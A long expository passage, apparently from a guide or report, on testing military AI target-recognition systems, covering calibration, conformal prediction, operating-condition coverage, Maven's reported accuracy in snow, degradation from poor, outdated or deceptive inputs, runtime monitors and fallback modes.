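A change in the base rate can spoil calibration even when the images look the same. Suppose a system is calibrated on a test set in which half the vehicles are military, and it gives a vehicle a 90% chance of being military. That means the evidence in the image favours "military" by nine to one. In a district where 5% of vehicles are military, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 19, so the odds afterwards are 9 to 19, or 32%. An evaluator who knows the new district's base rate can correct the scores, but in wartime that rate is usually a guess.

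### Conformal prediction

A system that uses conformal prediction reports a set of labels instead of one label with a percentage. The set should contain the right label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

1. The evaluator collects cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each case, the evaluator records the score that the model gave to the correct label.
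3. The evaluator ranks these scores from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.35.
4. For each new case, the system reports every label that scores at least 0.35.

A vehicle that scores 0.48 for "lorry", 0.41 for "missile launcher" and 0.11 for "bus" would therefore appear as "lorry or missile launcher". An officer can see at once that the system has not ruled out a harmless lorry.

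The method works even if the scores themselves are badly calibrated. If the new case resembles the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the top 90, which puts it at or above the cut-off. With α as the accepted error rate, here 10%, the guarantee is:

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

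The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any of the labelled ones would not change the probabilities. Images from a new sensor break this assumption, as do new images from a known sensor if the mix of targets has changed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed on a set of medical images that the guarantee held for familiar data but failed when either the images or the mix of diagnoses changed.

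The mix matters because the guarantee applies to the average across all targets, not to each type. Suppose 950 of 1,000 vehicles are civilian. If the sets contain the right label for 893 civilian vehicles but only 7 of the 50 military ones, the system still meets its 90% requirement. In a district where half the vehicles are military, the same system would include the right label only 54% of the time. An evaluator can reduce this risk by setting a separate cut-off for each type, if there are enough labelled examples of each.

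Researchers have developed corrections for changed conditions, but these tend to produce larger sets. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, limited the loss of coverage on standard image collections, but with larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes another correction, which requires users to know in advance what kinds of change to expect and also gave much larger sets than necessary. In the extreme case, a system could keep its guarantee by listing every label for every vehicle, which would not help the officer. The evaluator should therefore report both the average set size and how often the sets contain the right label.

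Labelled cases from the new conditions would repair both recalibration and conformal prediction. But someone must establish the truth about those cases to label them, and a unit that has just arrived in a new area may have no safe way to do so.

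## Measuring performance across operating conditions

Accuracy and calibration figures hold only for the conditions in which testers gathered the data. In the 2021 Air Force test, for example, a target-recognition program did badly after the sensor and viewing angle changed. An evaluator therefore has to list the conditions that could affect a system, choose which combinations of them to test, and state which conditions the tests did not cover.

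Researchers in automatic target recognition, which uses software to identify military vehicles in sensor data, faced this problem decades ago. In the 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force collected airborne radar images of tanks and other vehicles in a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Radar shows a vehicle as a pattern of bright reflections, which can change greatly when the vehicle turns or the radar is at a different height.

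MSTAR separated standard operating conditions from extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. Usually, the radar points down at an angle of 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images. Extended conditions involve larger differences, such as a 30-degree angle, another version of the same tank, a turned turret or extra fuel drums.

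A high score under standard conditions shows that software can recognise the same vehicles from almost the same angle. This is a sensible first test, because a program that fails it needs no further testing. Extended conditions range from a fuel drum to a new viewing angle, so a single score for all of them would again hide which ones caused the errors.

### Listing the conditions

Testers of target recognition usually sort conditions by whether they concern the target, its surroundings or the sensor.

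| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Target | Type and version, turret position, added equipment, camouflage, moving or parked |
| Surroundings | Terrain, vegetation, snow, haze, light, nearby vehicles |
| Sensor | Kind of sensor, resolution, distance, viewing angle |

A tool that transcribes radio traffic needs a different list, with dialect, background noise and military slang on it.

Aviation engineers call such a list an operational design domain. Developers of self-driving cars tend to build theirs from scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts from the data the software will receive. The second approach suits imagery well because a tester can sort thousands of images much more consistently by brightness, distance and angle than by scenarios such as "a convoy crosses a bridge at dusk".

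The evaluator then divides each condition into a few bands, such as viewing angles of 15 to 30, 30 to 45 and 45 to 60 degrees, and excludes combinations that can't occur, such as snow in a tropical lowland.

The hard part is knowing which conditions to list. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, point out that developers of trained models often write down no boundaries and hope that a very large training set will include everything. The conditions that affect performance may be unknown at the start, and it can be difficult to tell from an image which of them were present. Testers should therefore record the weather, time, distance and angle when they collect each image. They can add to the list by asking the unit's analysts what makes images hard to read and by looking for patterns in the system's earlier errors.

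### Varying several conditions at once

The obvious way to test the list is to change one condition at a time. In an invented example, a system finds this share of the tanks in four sets of images:

| | No camouflage net | Camouflage net |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground | 95% | 90% |
| Snow | 85% | 40% |

Testing each condition separately would show a loss of 5 percentage points from the net and 10 from snow. Adding the two losses would predict 80% for netted tanks in snow, twice the real figure. The effect of one condition depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

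In a designed experiment, testers decide beforehand which conditions each trial will combine, so that they can separate the effects of those conditions. They often can't do this with a unit's existing footage. If all the snow footage came from one old camera, for example, they can't tell whether the snow or the camera caused the errors, however they analyse it.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used a designed experiment to find out which conditions matter for detecting aircraft in satellite images. They repeatedly trained a model from scratch on images that lacked one combination of conditions, keeping the training set size and model design the same. They then compared the model's performance on test images with that combination to its performance on the remaining test images.

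Image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle had no clear effect on either. The researchers tested these five conditions on precision, recall and a score that combines the two, and with fifteen comparisons, a few can look significant by chance. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by fifteen to allow for this leaves only landscape and time of day significant. The viewing angle result also applies only to satellite photographs, so evaluators of radar systems can't rely on it.

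This kind of experiment requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train many models. A buyer who has neither would need the supplier to run it.

### Combinatorial coverage

Ten conditions with three bands each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Nobody can film tanks in all of them. Software testers face the same difficulty with programs that have many settings, and they often settle for testing every pair of settings at least once. Here is an invented plan for three conditions with two values each:

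| Trial | Ground | Weather | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Clear | Day |
| 2 | Open | Snow | Night |
| 3 | Forest | Clear | Night |
| 4 | Forest | Snow | Day |

There are three ways to pick two of the conditions and four ways to set their values, which makes 12 pairs, such as "forest, snow" or "snow, night". The four trials contain all 12, whereas testing every full combination would take eight. The reduction in trials grows quickly as conditions are added. For the ten conditions above, about 15 well-chosen trials contain every pair. Each trial still needs enough images to estimate an error rate, so 15 trials could mean several thousand images.

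Combinatorial coverage is the share of the possible combinations that a set of data contains:

coverage = combinations present / combinations possible

If the tester dropped trial 4, the pairs "forest, snow", "forest, day" and "snow, day" would go untested, and coverage of pairs would fall to 9/12, or 75%. Tests that cover every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. For example, none of the four trials takes place in a snowy forest at night.

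Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare two sets of data. They count the combinations in the new set that are missing from the old one:

uncovered share = combinations in the new set but not in the old / combinations in the new set

When the old set is the training data and the new set comes from where a unit will use the system, a high share is a warning that many situations there will be new to the model.

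Coverage has drawn criticism, partly because it counts many combinations that never occur in nature. Removing impossible combinations from the list resolves some of this criticism. A more troublesome limitation is that the basic measure records only whether a combination is present, so one blurred picture of a tank in a snowy forest counts as much as a thousand good ones.

### An aircraft detector moved to a new place

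Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *ATTL*, tested the measure on a model that judged whether a 20-by-20-pixel satellite image contained an aeroplane. They trained it on images of Southern California, where it was 98% accurate. On images of Northern California, its accuracy fell to 92.2%, almost quadrupling its error rate. A model trained on the northern images lost no accuracy on the southern ones.

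Location was the only condition recorded for the images, so the researchers derived twelve conditions from the colours in each image, such as the average amount of red and how much the brightness varied. They split each condition into three bands and paired each band with the presence or absence of a plane, which made 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
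| Number of images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Combinations present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Of these, missing from the other set | 1 (2%) | 8 (12%) |

The southern set was twice as large but less varied. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) lists the eight combinations it lacked. All of them involved planes, and four were planes in images with little red, green or blue light or low overall brightness. The southern model was trained on dark images and on images of planes, but on hardly any dark images of planes.

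Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, say that the coverage measure could have predicted the drop. Ahamed and colleagues claim only a correlation, which is all the evidence supports. They chose the southern set as the starting point because they had already seen the loss of accuracy. Testing both directions between two places also amounts to a single comparison, so the measure could have indicated the right direction by chance. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) add some support from a different task, handwritten digit recognition, where coverage helped them pick out test sets that lowered a model's performance.

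The team also tested whether coverage could guide the choice of new training images. When they added 879 northern images containing combinations missing from the training data, accuracy in the north rose to 97.1%. Adding 879 northern images at random raised it to 96.2%, so most of the gain came from adding northern images of any kind. It is doubtful that targeting caused even the remaining 0.9-point difference, because the targeted test was probably easier. The researchers removed the added images from the test, which took the unfamiliar cases out of the targeted test but left most of them in the random one.

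### Maven's results in snow

The best-known public figures on how conditions affect a military system concern Maven. York (2024) relays them from Bloomberg in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate fell to 30% in snow.

The same Bloomberg report opens with a success, as excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). On a summer evening in 2020 at a base in North Carolina, the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Both accounts can be accurate, because a summer exercise on home ground is close to MSTAR's standard conditions, unlike a winter in Ukraine.

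York's summary omits information an evaluator would want, including the number of images, the false alarm rate, and whether the soldiers and the software were tested on the same images. It also gives no figure for how soldiers performed on snow images. If their 84% fell to 50% there, harder images would explain much of Maven's drop in snow. If it stayed near 84%, the software would be the main cause.

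The figures are now old. The soldiers who told Probasco that performance dropped in changing weather also said that they worked with developers to improve it, but how much it improved is not recorded. Probasco left out technical details because Maven is in operational use and she thought it inappropriate to publish them, which helps to explain why newer figures are hard to find. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, cites Maven among its examples and notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. The 30% figure is therefore not reliable evidence of Maven's accuracy in snow today, but without test results there is also no basis for assuming that the problem has gone.

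### Reweighting the results to a mission

A system's average accuracy across conditions depends on how often each condition occurred in the test. In an invented example, a system is 92% accurate in clear weather, 80% in haze and 35% in snow. Most of the test images show clear weather, but the unit using the system expects to spend much of its mission in snow.

| Weather | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of mission |
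|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 92% | 85% | 30% |
| Haze | 80% | 12% | 30% |
| Snow | 35% | 3% | 40% |
| Average | | 89% | 66% |

Each average multiplies the accuracy in each kind of weather by its share and adds the results:

- Test: 0.85 × 92 + 0.12 × 80 + 0.03 × 35 = 88.9
- Mission: 0.30 × 92 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.40 × 35 = 65.6

The software is the same in both columns. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 89% test result, but the unit would still get a wrong answer about one time in three.

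The mission figure is also much less certain than the test average. Suppose the test had 2,000 independent images, of which 60 showed snow. The margin of error for accuracy in snow is then about 12 points either way. Snow hardly affects the test average, which has a margin of 1.3 points. But snow makes up 40% of the mission, so the mission figure of 66% has a margin of about 5 points. If the tester had divided the same 2,000 images equally among the three kinds of weather, that margin would have been 1.8 points. Testers can therefore get a more precise mission figure by deciding which missions matter before they collect the images.

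The mission mix is a forecast, and the average accuracy depends on it. If snow took up 60% of the time and the other two conditions 20% each, average accuracy would be 55%. The evaluator should therefore publish the accuracy for each condition, so that a unit can recalculate the average using its own mission mix when the forecast changes. An officer in a snowstorm also needs the 35% accuracy for snow rather than the average.

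Reweighting can't show how a system performs in untested conditions. Suppose a tenth of the mission will take place in fog, where nobody tested the system, and the other nine-tenths follow the mix in the table. The system might get everything in fog wrong or everything right, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 69%. Leaving fog out and reporting 66% means assuming that the system is as accurate in fog as it is on average elsewhere.

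The method also assumes that accuracy in snow will be the same during the mission as it was during the test. This assumption fails if the test used dark green tanks and the enemy paints its tanks white. If two conditions interact, the evaluator has to reweight by their combinations, which requires test images of each combination.

### Stating the tested envelope

The tested envelope is the set of operating conditions in which testers have measured the system's performance, including those in which it did badly. In the weather example, snow is inside the envelope because testers measured accuracy there, and the low accuracy they found is a good reason not to use the system in snow. Fog is outside the envelope because the system was not tested in it, so its accuracy in fog is unknown.

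Some researchers use the word "envelope" differently. Cody, Adams and colleagues consider a system outside its operating envelope when it fails to generalise to current conditions. Lanus and Freeman estimate an envelope from the combinations in the training data. However, a model may not learn everything its training data cover, and only testing can show whether it has. Evaluators who see the word in a supplier's brochure should ask what the supplier means by it.

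A useful statement gives the conditions, the amount of evidence and the result. For the invented system it might run:

| Conditions | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parked tanks, open ground, daylight, clear | 1,700 | 92% |
| The same in haze | 240 | 80% |
| The same in snow | 60 | 35% (range 23% to 47%) |
| Night, forest, fog or moving tanks | None | Unknown |

Suppliers often state ranges, such as "distances up to 5 km, by day or night", instead of listing the combinations of conditions they tested. A reader will take this to include night at 5 km, but if every night image was taken from within 1 km, nobody tested that combination. The evaluator should therefore list the tested combinations or say which ones within the range were not tested.

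Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe how a staff could use such a record when a model trained in the desert has to be used in the Arctic. If the data cover the new conditions well enough, the staff use the model. If another model has better coverage, they use that one. If some conditions remain uncovered, they can require closer human oversight in those conditions, or collect images to fill the gaps and retrain.

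The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, so repeating a few of the trials with the whole system and its users is worthwhile.

### What US test guidance asks for

The main American rules for this work are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing, in which independent testers judge whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It requires test organisations to define the operational space, collect evidence and explain the system's expected performance "across the full space".

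The manual also calls for an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those the model learned from. It should grow over time. Test plans must describe how well the data cover the expected conditions and address circumstances that could push the system outside its known limits.

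Testers must also set criteria for deciding when they have tested enough. The manual suggests measuring how different the test data are from the training data, and comparing the combinations of features in the data with those in the place of use. The second measure amounts to combinatorial coverage, though the manual does not call it that. The manual also lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers are expected to use. It sets no minimum for either measure, so whoever approves the test plan has to decide what is enough. A programme could report 60% coverage of pairs and still satisfy the wording.

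The manual's largest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or to software that learns by trial and error, though an update is promised when test methods for them mature. Its subject matter includes Maven's vision models but not the language models that developers have added to Maven. Conditions are harder to list for a language model because reports can vary in topic, length, source and wording, but a tester can still apply the same approach.

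The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, while a system is still in development. A 2025 briefing from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, described the whole body of test policy as still evolving, so a tester should confirm which version of the manual is in force before basing a plan on it.

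### Conditions that nobody listed

A list of test conditions may give false comfort, because war produces situations that no tester listed. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, acknowledges part of this problem in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), which states that the technology's complexity makes it impossible to test all operating conditions. Lanus and Freeman add that militaries often choose trained models because they hope the models will cope with conditions that nobody met before deployment. Testing only the listed conditions can't confirm that the models will cope with others.

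The objection is right that a list has limits, but many known failures arose under foreseeable conditions, such as snow in Ukraine or a different viewing angle. A staff that tests the ordinary conditions before anyone acts on the output will find many of the failures it is likely to meet.

Testers can also get some idea of how a system handles unfamiliar conditions by leaving one condition out of the training data, as Lanus, Lee and Freeman did, and measuring how far performance falls when it appears in the test. If performance falls by 50 points when snow is left out and by 5 when dusk is left out, the staff learn that the loss from an unfamiliar condition can be severe and varies widely. This method probably understates the danger, because testers can leave out only conditions they have thought of. An enemy trying to deceive the software chooses differently, so deception needs separate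 tests.

Software can also flag images that look unlike the training data, which requires no list. Cody, Adams and colleagues used a network's internal description of the images to measure how far each northern image lay from the southern ones. They report that the images the model got wrong tended to lie further away. For images without a plane, however, the average distance was nearly the same whether the model was right or wrong, so an alarm based on distance would have missed many errors.

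An incomplete list of conditions is still useful if staff treat the system's performance under unlisted conditions as unknown. Suppose a unit moves from farmland to a city full of smoke and wrecked vehicles, neither of which is on the list. The officer can still see that the record covers only open ground in daylight, and can have analysts check every detection until there are results from the city.

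## Measuring degradation when inputs are poor, outdated or falsified

A system that performs well in every listed condition can still fail when its inputs go wrong during use. Evaluators test four causes of degradation separately because some are much harder to notice than others. Everyone in a command post can see when a video link fails, but a ten-year-old database entry looks just like a new one.

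| Process | What the tester varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or missing feeds | The amount of noise or loss, and which source fails | Half the drone video never arrives |
| Ageing data | The time since the last update of the database or training data | A register lists a depot that closed last year |
| Change in the enemy | Which equipment or tactics are new to the system | Launchers appear on a new type of lorry |
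| Deception or corruption | The kind and share of false data, and what the deceiver knows | Somebody plants false reports |

In each case the tester records how performance changes as the inputs get worse, at what point it drops below the requirement, and whether the system's confidence scores drop too. The tester also measures how long users take to notice the decline and how long the system takes to recover.

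### Gradual and abrupt failure

In an invented example, a tester withholds a growing share of the inputs from two systems. The unit requires 85% accuracy.

| Inputs lost | Accuracy of A | Average confidence of A | Accuracy of B | Average confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 25% | 88% | 89% | 96% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 75% | 65% | 68% | 30% | 95% |

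Plotting accuracy against the share of inputs lost gives a degradation curve. If accuracy falls in a straight line between 25% and 50% loss, the systems drop below 85% at these points:

- A: 25 + 25 × (88 − 85) / (88 − 78) = 32.5%
- B: 25 + 25 × (96 − 85) / (96 − 60) = 32.6%

Both systems fail the requirement at about 33% loss, so they would look equal in a report that gave only this figure. A test that stopped at 25% loss would favour B. But between 25% and 50% loss, B's accuracy falls 3.6 times as fast as A's. At 50% loss, four in ten of B's outputs are wrong, but its average confidence is still 95%. Users of A would see its confidence scores drop and could start checking its outputs, while users of B would get no such warning.

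The straight lines between tested levels are only a guess. B might stay at 96% until 45% of the inputs are missing, or fall sharply when just 26% are missing. A tester who finds a large drop between two neighbouring levels should run the next trials at levels between them.

B could still be the better purchase. If a unit receives all its inputs on 80% of its missions, loses a quarter of them on 15% and loses half on 5%, B averages 95.0% accuracy and A averages 93.1%. The unit can also count missing video frames, so it could stop using B whenever more than a quarter are missing.

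The effect of losing frames depends on the pattern of loss as well as the amount. If a quarter of the frames drop out at random, most vehicles still appear in some of the others, but if the link fails for 15 minutes in every hour, some vehicles never appear.

### Experiments with poor aerial images

Militaries rarely publish degradation curves, so the most detailed public figures come from civilian research. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three programs that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs. The researchers darkened the images or added effects such as smoke, dust, rain and glare, each at three strengths. They kept each program's confidence cut-off at the value they had chosen on clear images, because a crew can't retune its software mid-mission.

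Darkness did the most damage. On images taken from lower altitude, a program called Faster R-CNN found 88% of the people in the original pictures, 42% with a third of the light, 8% with 13% of the light and nobody with 4.5%. On images taken from high altitude, the mildest darkening reversed the ranking of the programs:

| Program | People found in original images | People found with a third of the light |
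|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 79.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv11 | 76.9% | 4.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.5% | 45.1% |

Faster R-CNN still found almost half the people, so the darkened pictures contained usable information that the other two programs missed. Lowering the cut-off for those two programs would not have fixed this, because their score across all possible cut-offs also fell sharply.

The programs mostly stopped drawing boxes and rarely drew them in the wrong place. An operator therefore can't tell a frame with nobody in it from one in which the software has missed everyone. A missing box has no confidence score, so a tester who only averages the scores will overlook the missed detections. Glare instead raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms on the lower-altitude images from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%.

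Because the darkness was artificial, the researchers also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night photographs, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs showed lit city streets, while the model had been trained on staged rescue scenes, so darkness may not be the only reason it missed so many. Retraining on moderately dark images raised its detection rate at the darkest artificial level from zero to 19%, but the retrained model still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs. The work is a preprint by two high-school students, who have published their code and results, so a buyer can check the findings and run the same test on another detector.

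Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest thermal cameras for searches at night. These cameras need their own degradation tests, because *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that standard infrared detectors perform much worse as simulated fog or frost gets heavier.

Results from different tests are hard to compare. Under the heaviest artificial rain, YOLOv11 found 86% of people in the lower-altitude images and 6% in the high-altitude ones. This is probably because the researchers scaled the rain streaks to the size of the whole image, so the streaks were far larger relative to the people in the high-altitude images, which were bigger. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that "severity 3" can mean very different amounts of distortion even within one benchmark.

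Results for cloud are also hard to compare across tests. In *REOBench* (2025), artificial cloud lowered the score of SatMAE, a model for satellite images, from 62.3 to 57.9 out of 100 on a detection task. Moderate artificial cloud reduced performance far more in the test by Lehmann and colleagues. The tasks, measures and clouds all differed, so these results don't establish that SatMAE is more robust to cloud. Testers should state the strength of an artificial effect in physical terms, such as the share of light remaining or the length of the blur in pixels.

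### Losing a whole source

Many systems combine several sources, and one of them may fail completely. *Missing Data as Augmentation in the Earth Observation Domain* (2025) compares nine models that make estimates from six sources, including optical and radar images. These are the average percentage errors of three of them:

| Model | All six sources | Radar missing | Only optical images left |
|---|---|---|---|
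| ISensD-co | 19.1% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| FCoM-av | 17.3% | 17.8% | 90.7% |
| FCoM-ga | 15.0% | 15.6% | 25.2% |

ISensD-co and FCoM-av resemble systems A and B. FCoM-av is slightly better than ISensD-co with all sources or without radar, but its estimates are useless when only optical images remain. FCoM-ga has the lowest error of all nine models with complete data and still performs well when much of the data is missing, so a buyer doesn't always have to choose between accuracy with complete data and robustness to missing data.

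*On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (2025) tested six models and found that the effect of a missing source depends on the task, the model's design and how well the sources complement each other. A tester therefore has to remove each source in turn, and then the combinations that could plausibly fail together, such as video and radar feeds that rely on the same antenna.

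### Ageing data

A database of sites becomes less accurate as the world changes. Suppose 0.5% of the sites change use each month and nobody updates their entries. After a year 1 − 0.995¹², or 5.8%, of the entries are wrong, and after five years 26% are. The software's confidence scores would probably not fall, because nothing in the database has changed. The entry behind the Minab strike was out of date in this way. To measure the effect, a tester can load copies of the database from one month, one year and five years ago and score the resulting target nominations against the present use of each site.

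Training data also become outdated. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this problem in a series of studies for the US Air Force. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied tools that detect network intrusions and malicious software. They found that the data these tools process in use can differ enough from the training data to limit their effectiveness significantly. Both the quality and the age of the data mattered, and where only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on.

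They recommend splitting the data by date, training the model on an early period and testing it on later ones. The drop in performance from period to period gives a decay rate, which the tester can use to estimate the system's shelf life before it needs complete retraining. In a hypothetical case where accuracy starts at 96% and falls by one point a month, a system that must stay at or above 90% has a shelf life of six months.

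Steier and colleagues also suggest the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which can reveal changed data before anyone has labelled them. It compares how a measurement, such as the length of network connections, is spread in the old and new data:

D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of values no greater than x. If 70% of connections used to last ten seconds or less and 45% do now, D is at least 0.25. With 100,000 connections in each set, though, a D of about 0.006 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test can flag changes too small to affect accuracy.

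Randomly splitting data into training and test sets hides how a model's performance degrades over time, because later data ends up in the training set. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) criticises this practice in tests of intrusion detectors. *TESSERACT* (2024) instead tested malware detectors on 259,230 Android samples from a five-year period, kept in date order, and found that regular tuning could improve performance significantly.

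A decay rate also depends heavily on the test data. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences in malware detectors' performance between two collections of Android apps from the same period. A decay rate estimated from malware would be an even poorer guide for a tank detector, because tank designs change much more slowly than malware. A unit that has its own dated records should estimate the rate from those.

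### Changes in the enemy's equipment and behaviour

An enemy can suddenly change its equipment or tactics, so a decay rate measured in peacetime may greatly overstate how long a system will stay reliable. Testers can simulate such a change by leaving one type of vehicle out of the training data and then testing the system on it. They can do the same with snow or dusk. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has called for tests against battlefield conditions that were absent from training.

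Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) describe a similar difficulty in another volume of the RAND series. Air Force units deploy with packages of spare parts meant to last 30 days. Models trained on records of the A-10C aircraft predicted which parts would fail better than the existing process did, but it is unclear whether packages based on peacetime data would suit a war. The models also could not estimate truly rare failures, which may be more common in wartime. Regular retraining could help the models adapt, but only once wartime records begin to arrive.

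Trained models can sometimes cope better with change than older methods. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in the RAND volume on mission planning, compared AI with conventional optimisation for planning routes through enemy airspace. AI usually did worse, but an optimiser solves a fixed problem, and they concluded that AI can be more robust when new threats appear during a flight. A tester who used only fixed maps would miss this advantage.

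Time to detection depends on how many outputs people check and what makes them raise an alarm. Suppose analysts check ten random outputs a day and raise an alarm if at least three are wrong. While the true error rate is 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.2% a day, or about one false alarm every three months. If a new enemy vehicle pushes the error rate to 25%, the daily chance of an alarm rises to 47%, so the analysts will notice after about two days on average. A rise to 15% would take them five or six days to notice. In an exercise, testers can introduce such a change without warning and compare the real delay with this calculation.

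Accuracy takes longer to recover if developers have to collect and label examples of a new vehicle before they can retrain the model. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how developers of Ukraine's Delta battlefield system updated the live software while units were fighting. Rapid updates can shorten recovery, but each one may introduce new errors. Testers should therefore record when accuracy returns to the required level, which may be days after an update.

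### Deception and corrupted data

An enemy can hide equipment, build decoys, feed false signals to sensors or tamper with stored data. Random noise is a poor substitute for such deception in a test, because noise affects easy and hard cases alike, while an enemy will look for the cases the system gets wrong. Suppose a system fails to recognise a launcher from 1% of viewing angles. Its error rate in a test using randomly chosen angles would be 1%, but an enemy who knew those angles and could control how the launcher appeared might escape detection nearly every time.

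Testers who play the enemy usually report an attack success rate, the share of previously correct outputs that deception made wrong. If 50 of 200 correct outputs become wrong, the rate is 25%. Testers should also report how much they knew about the system and how many attempts they made. A 25% rate is much more worrying if they had only public information than if they could inspect the model for months.

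The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study on testing the Air Force's AI, recommends that testers attack the AI component's availability (trying to stop it working), integrity (trying to alter its data or outputs) and confidentiality (trying to extract information from it). Confidentiality matters for reliability because an enemy who learns how a model works can deceive it more easily.

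Using more sources protects a system from false reports only if the sources are independent. If three unrelated sources each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is 0.1%. If all three repeat the same original report, the chance is still 10%. Software that counts reports without tracing their origin could therefore assign high confidence to a claim based on one false report. To test for this, evaluators can plant false reports in a copy of the database and repeat some of them in several sources. They record how many reach an officer, whether the confidence scores fall and how long the staff take to find the false reports.

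Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that militaries make their systems more useful but also more exposed when they add commercial and public data. It reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents the case as an example of the risk of mixing sources and doesn't claim that anyone had falsified them.

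Outdated training data can also make a model easier to deceive. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, accuracy on both ordinary and deliberately altered samples fell as the gap between training and test data grew. Retraining on a growing stock of data reduced the loss of robustness but did not remove it. A deception test on a newly trained model may therefore overstate how well the same model would resist deception a year later.

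Recovering from corrupted data takes longer than recovering from a lost feed. Video returns when jamming stops, but false entries stay in the database until somebody finds them, and summaries that drew on them may remain even longer. If the false data entered the training set, developers may have to retrain the model. The tester should keep timing the recovery until staff have corrected the last affected output.

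### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A system's own confidence may not fall when its inputs are poor, so developers can add a monitor that warns users when something is wrong. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) groups monitors by whether they examine the input, the model's internal calculations or its output.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a monitor that uses a detector's internal calculations to measure how far an image lies from typical clean ones. They evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 50%. The monitor's AUROC was 88.6% on the mildest artificial damage and 97.1% on the most severe, compared with 52.9% and 77.7% for the best monitor based on raw confidence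 scores.

The monitor also scored 84% to 97% on drone images from a collection it had not been trained on. It did less well in real heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog, scoring 64% to 91% across tests. After the researchers added simulated weather to its training, it scored 72% to 97% on these tests.

An AUROC doesn't show how many alerts staff will receive. As with rare targets, false alerts can outnumber correct ones when few images are degraded. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 degraded images and 5% of 1,900 clean ones, it raises 90 correct alerts and 95 false ones, and misses the other ten degraded images. Becker and colleagues set the cut-off by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate on clean images, and note that it may need to be reset if the camera changes.

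A detector can succeed on an unfamiliar or degraded image and fail on a clear one. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) therefore proposes a monitor that predicts the detector's current detection rate. This is closer to what an officer needs, because two conditions that look different may have the same effect on the detector. Whichever kind of monitor a supplier offers, the evaluator should check its alerts against the detector's actual errors.

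Image monitors can't flag an outdated database entry, and they may miss a forgery that looks like an ordinary picture. Those cases need other checks, such as an alert when nobody has observed a site for a year or when several reports share one origin.

### Fallback modes

An alert is useful only if the staff have another way to do the task. They might take a new image, switch to another sensor or model, send the case to an analyst, or stop using the system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that a military should have a fallback or "kill switch" in place before it deploys an AI system.

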